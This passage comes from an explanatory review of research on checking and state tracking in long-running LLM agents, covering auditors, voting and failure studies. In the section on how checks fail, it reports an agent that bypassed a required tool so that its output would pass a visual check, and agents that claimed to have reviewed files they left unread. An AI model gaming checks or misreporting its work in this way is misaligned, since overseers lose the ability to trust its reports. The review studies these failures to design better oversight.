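Here $P_X$ is the share of gaps of type $X$ (things to learn or things to do) that stayed open throughout the window, $S$ is the share of steps without progress, and $R$ measures how often the relevant part of the belief repeats. If every gap stayed open and 80% of steps made no progress, the score would be at most 0.2. When the score falls below a threshold, the harness restricts the agent's next action. It may block the step that keeps failing, break a repeating cycle or require new evidence. This should interrupt behaviour like Gemini's search for the Tea in *Pokémon*.

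Luo and colleagues tested three models on household tasks (ALFWorld), tool-use tasks with growing amounts of text (LOCA-Bench), software failures (RCA-100) and medical diagnosis (ClinDiag). The baselines were the full history, three ways of compressing or organising it, and LongHorizon-Harness. Progression of States scored highest in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3.7-Plus.

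| Design | ALFWorld | LOCA-Bench | RCA-100 | ClinDiag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 62.7% | 43.6% | 24.3% | 38.9% |
| LongHorizon-Harness | 72.4% | 52.6% | 26.2% | 40.6% |
| Progression of States | 88.8% | 56.4% | 38.8% | 45.0% |
| The same without validation | 73.9% | 44.6% | 31.1% | 44.5% |
| The same without trapping recovery | 73.1% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 42.4% |

The version without validation still writes out a belief, but on LOCA-Bench it did about as well as the full history with Qwen and GLM-5.3, and slightly worse with Kimi-K3. On those tasks, writing the state down helped little unless something checked it. The gains from Progression of States were smaller where the model was already good. GLM-5.3 solved 93.3% of the household tasks with the full history and 97.0% with Progression of States.

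On RCA-100, the method used 1.8 million tokens per case with Qwen, about five times as many as the full-history agent. Luo and colleagues didn't compare it with a plain agent given the same number of tokens, which could have made several attempts and taken the most common answer. Removing trapping recovery led to five fewer correct answers across RCA-100's 103 cases, a difference that could be chance.

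### Auditing the environment

LongHorizon-Harness comes closer to checking the record independently against the environment. Ma and colleagues divide the work among three roles. A manager keeps the record and writes a contract for one subtask at a time, but can't see or operate the computer. An executor carries out the subtask in a fresh context. An auditor inspects the result with read-only tools. The auditor receives the executor's report but not its reasoning, and must base its verdict on what it finds in the environment. The manager marks an item as completed only if a clean audit supports it.

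In the folder task, the executor might report that it had moved the photographs. The auditor would list both folders, find 15 files in the old one and report the subtask as incomplete, so "Photos moved" would not enter the record.

The cleanest comparison is on WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that combine desktop programs with the command line. Qwen 3.7-Plus in Claude Code passed 51.8% of the tasks alone and 80.7% when LongHorizon-Harness managed the same setup. With the harness, Qwen's success rate also rose from 69.7% to 77.2% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 2.8% to 8.3% on the long desktop tasks of OSWorld 2.0. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 7 to 12 completed tasks out of 34 on OSWorld. Auditing may not explain all of the OSWorld gain, because the baselines worked only through single actions on the screen, while the new harness could also use the command line.

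The other comparisons don't isolate the effect of the audits either, because the harness also gives the executor a fresh context and splits the job into subtasks. One of Ma and colleagues' examples shows what the explicit record can add by itself. The agent had to repair a spreadsheet and document its state before and after the repair. The plain agent made the repair before it had recorded all the original errors, and no later check of the spreadsheet could have recovered the missing ones. The manager in LongHorizon-Harness listed the missing evidence as pending, so the next executor collected it first.

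The auditor used between 19% and 38% of the tokens, depending on the benchmark. Total token use was 2.3 times the baseline on WeaveBench but 24% below it on Terminal-Bench. On 17 game tasks, Opus and Qwen both scored higher with the harness, but Opus used a third fewer tokens while Qwen used about three times as many. Ma and colleagues suggest that a stronger model needs fewer rounds of repair. Performance fell on a few kinds of short analytical task, and an auditor can't supply a skill the model lacks.

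In the diagnosis results in the table above, LongHorizon-Harness with GLM-5.3 did slightly worse on RCA-100 than the full history. This points to another limit, since an auditor can inspect a file but can't look up whether a hypothesis about why a server failed is correct.

### Better predictions with the same success

Both of these designs check the record after an action, whereas *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) compares two predictions before it. A language model picks an action and predicts how the action will change a graph of tasks, and a small network trained on real transitions makes its own prediction. If the two disagree strongly about which parts will change, the language model has to revise its prediction or choose another action.

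In live tests with GPT-4o mini on four planning benchmarks, adding an extra network reduced the share of false predicted states from 17.6% to 3.5% and used about 20% more tokens. The success rate was 100% with and without it.

Accurate tracking may still be useful, since a success rate of 100% leaves no room for improvement and the figures cover only completed episodes. In another live test on one of the benchmarks, success was 75.5% without the network and 79.5% with it. The setup also gives the agent the true state at the start of every step, so a false prediction lasts only until the next observation. These errors are frequent but short-lived, corresponding to a high $e$ and an $r$ close to one.

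The gap between state accuracy and task success was even wider in a test on knowledge graphs. The agent alone predicted 88.8% of states incorrectly but still completed 83.3% of the tasks. With the network, it predicted 79.7% of states incorrectly and completed 87.2% of the tasks. Song and Cai report a larger gain in success, from 66.8% for an agent that replans to 83.8%, but this result comes from a simulator calibrated to imitate GPT-4o mini, so it is weaker evidence about real agents.

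### A million steps without an error

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that made every move correctly using relatively small models that don't reason at length.

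MAKER gives each move to a fresh call of the model, which receives the current arrangement and returns the move and the new arrangement. It discards answers with warning signs such as a faulty format, then keeps sampling until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If each sample is right with probability $p$ and all wrong samples agree with each other, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

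$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}.$$

If each sample is right 99% of the time, requiring a three-vote lead for each move would give about a 34% chance of finishing without an error. Requiring a four-vote lead would raise that to about 99% and take roughly four samples per move. With only one sample per move, the run would almost certainly hit an error within the first thousand moves.

This is an easy case for tracking because the whole state fits in a short prompt and nothing outside the system can change it. Meyerson and colleagues also defined the steps in advance. They acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle and say they chose it to test how far reliable execution can scale.

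In the repair model, voting lowers $e$ but leaves $r$ at zero, so if a wrong arrangement won the vote, every later call would start from it. Voting wouldn't have helped the folder agent either, because ten copies that all read "photos moved" would agree that the old folder was empty.

### Which errors a check would reach

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs. Agents responded in about a third, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the false state. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief behind it.

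For each run, Wang and colleagues also judged which controls could have seen and reached the error.

| Control | Share of runs it would have reached |
|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% |
| Task requirements fixed at the start | 67% |
| Rechecking beliefs against the environment | 43% |
| A rule for stopping stalled runs | 40% |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% |

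Rechecking the environment addresses fewer than half of these errors, partly because some lay in the plan or in a garbled task description. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs; in 56, it would have restored the same faulty plan, task description or stopping rule.

These shares are the judgements of a language model whose reliability no human checked, and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. The study also covers only failures, so it can't show how often a judge would have interrupted a run that was going well. Almost none of the runs changed a shared system, where a missing check can do the most damage.

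### How a check can fail

Checks take time that the agent may need for the rest of the task. *LemonHarness Technical Report* (Ren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that tells the agent how much time remains, partly because agents can keep verifying an acceptable solution until time runs out.

A check can also examine the wrong thing. In one of Ma and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to apply heading styles through the word processor. The plain agent edited the file's code directly instead. Its headings looked right, so a check based on a screenshot would have passed them, but they scored zero. An agent may also report a check it didn't carry out. Wang and colleagues cite a study of code review in which agents left some of the assigned files unread in 68% of runs. In four out of five of those runs, the agents said they had covered everything or didn't mention the gap.

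A second check adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. The probability that both miss an error is the first check's miss rate multiplied by the second's miss rate on the errors the first one missed. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of errors would together miss 1%. If the second misses 80% of the errors that got past the first, together they miss 8%. The Belief Sentinel is at risk of this because it uses the same model and evidence as the agent. The auditor in LongHorizon-Harness usually shares the executor's model too, but it gathers its own evidence.

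Finally, a correct check can become outdated if someone changes the world before the agent acts. An auditor could find `drafts` empty at step 85, and the colleague could save five documents there at step 90. To prevent this, the agent can use an action that takes effect only if the condition still holds. `rmdir` removes a folder only if it is empty at that moment, so it leaves no gap between check and action. Some databases and file services can similarly reject a change if the item's version has changed since the agent read it.

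### When to check

A check is worth making when the damage it is likely to prevent exceeds its cost. If an entry is wrong with probability $p$, the check catches a wrong entry with probability $d$, and acting on it would cost $L$, this means

$$p\,d\,L > c,$$

where $c$ is the cost of the check. An entry that nothing has checked becomes less reliable with age. At an error rate of 0.002 per step, it is wrong with a probability of 2% after ten steps and 33% after 200. But $L$ varies far more, from the few seconds it takes to reopen a file to the loss of a year's lecture notes.

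Irreversible steps are therefore the first place to check. Ren and colleagues cite SABER, a study that found only 14 to 18% of agents' steps changed anything in the environment. One wrong step of this kind reduced the odds of success by 57 to 82%, compared with 7 to 15% for other wrong steps. At that rate, an agent that checked before every change would make about 28 to 36 checks in a 200-step task, and fewer if it checked only before changes it couldn't undo. In the photographs example, the agent would list `old/photos` just before deleting it.

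The second occasion to check is after a command fails or returns nothing. The folder agent treated a lack of output as success, but treating it as failure can be just as harmful. A payment may go through even though the confirmation is lost, and an agent that tries again will pay twice. Wang and colleagues cite UndoBench, a test of recovery from such faults, in which simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. The agent should first check the payment's status with the payment service. If it can't find out, it should record the result as unknown. Giving each payment a fixed identifier also lets the service detect a repeat.

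It is harder to know when to check for errors that look plausible. In another study that Wang and colleagues cite, agents flagged 91% of explicit tool errors but only 59% of wrong values that looked reasonable. An agent that checks only after something visibly goes wrong would miss many of these plausible errors.

The third occasion for a check is a compaction, because the agent is about to rely on a summary it can no longer compare with its full history. *FlowState* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) links each entry in the record to the tool output behind it, so the agent can reopen the evidence later. With the same model, this raised the pass rate on simulated airline and shop service by about 14 percentage points over keeping the full history, while using 41% fewer tokens. Old output can reveal a bad summary, but it can't show what has changed since. A memory system such as StateMem can't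 show this either, because it rechecks facts against other facts in its store. To find out what has changed, the agent has to list the folders again.

Listing the folders won't recover the restriction on `contracts`, because the disk has no record of it. The harness has to keep the user's original instructions word for word, outside anything it summarises. LongHorizon-Harness does this by giving the original task to the manager, the executor and the auditor in every round. An auditor that finds `contracts` has moved can then check the move against the user's instructions.
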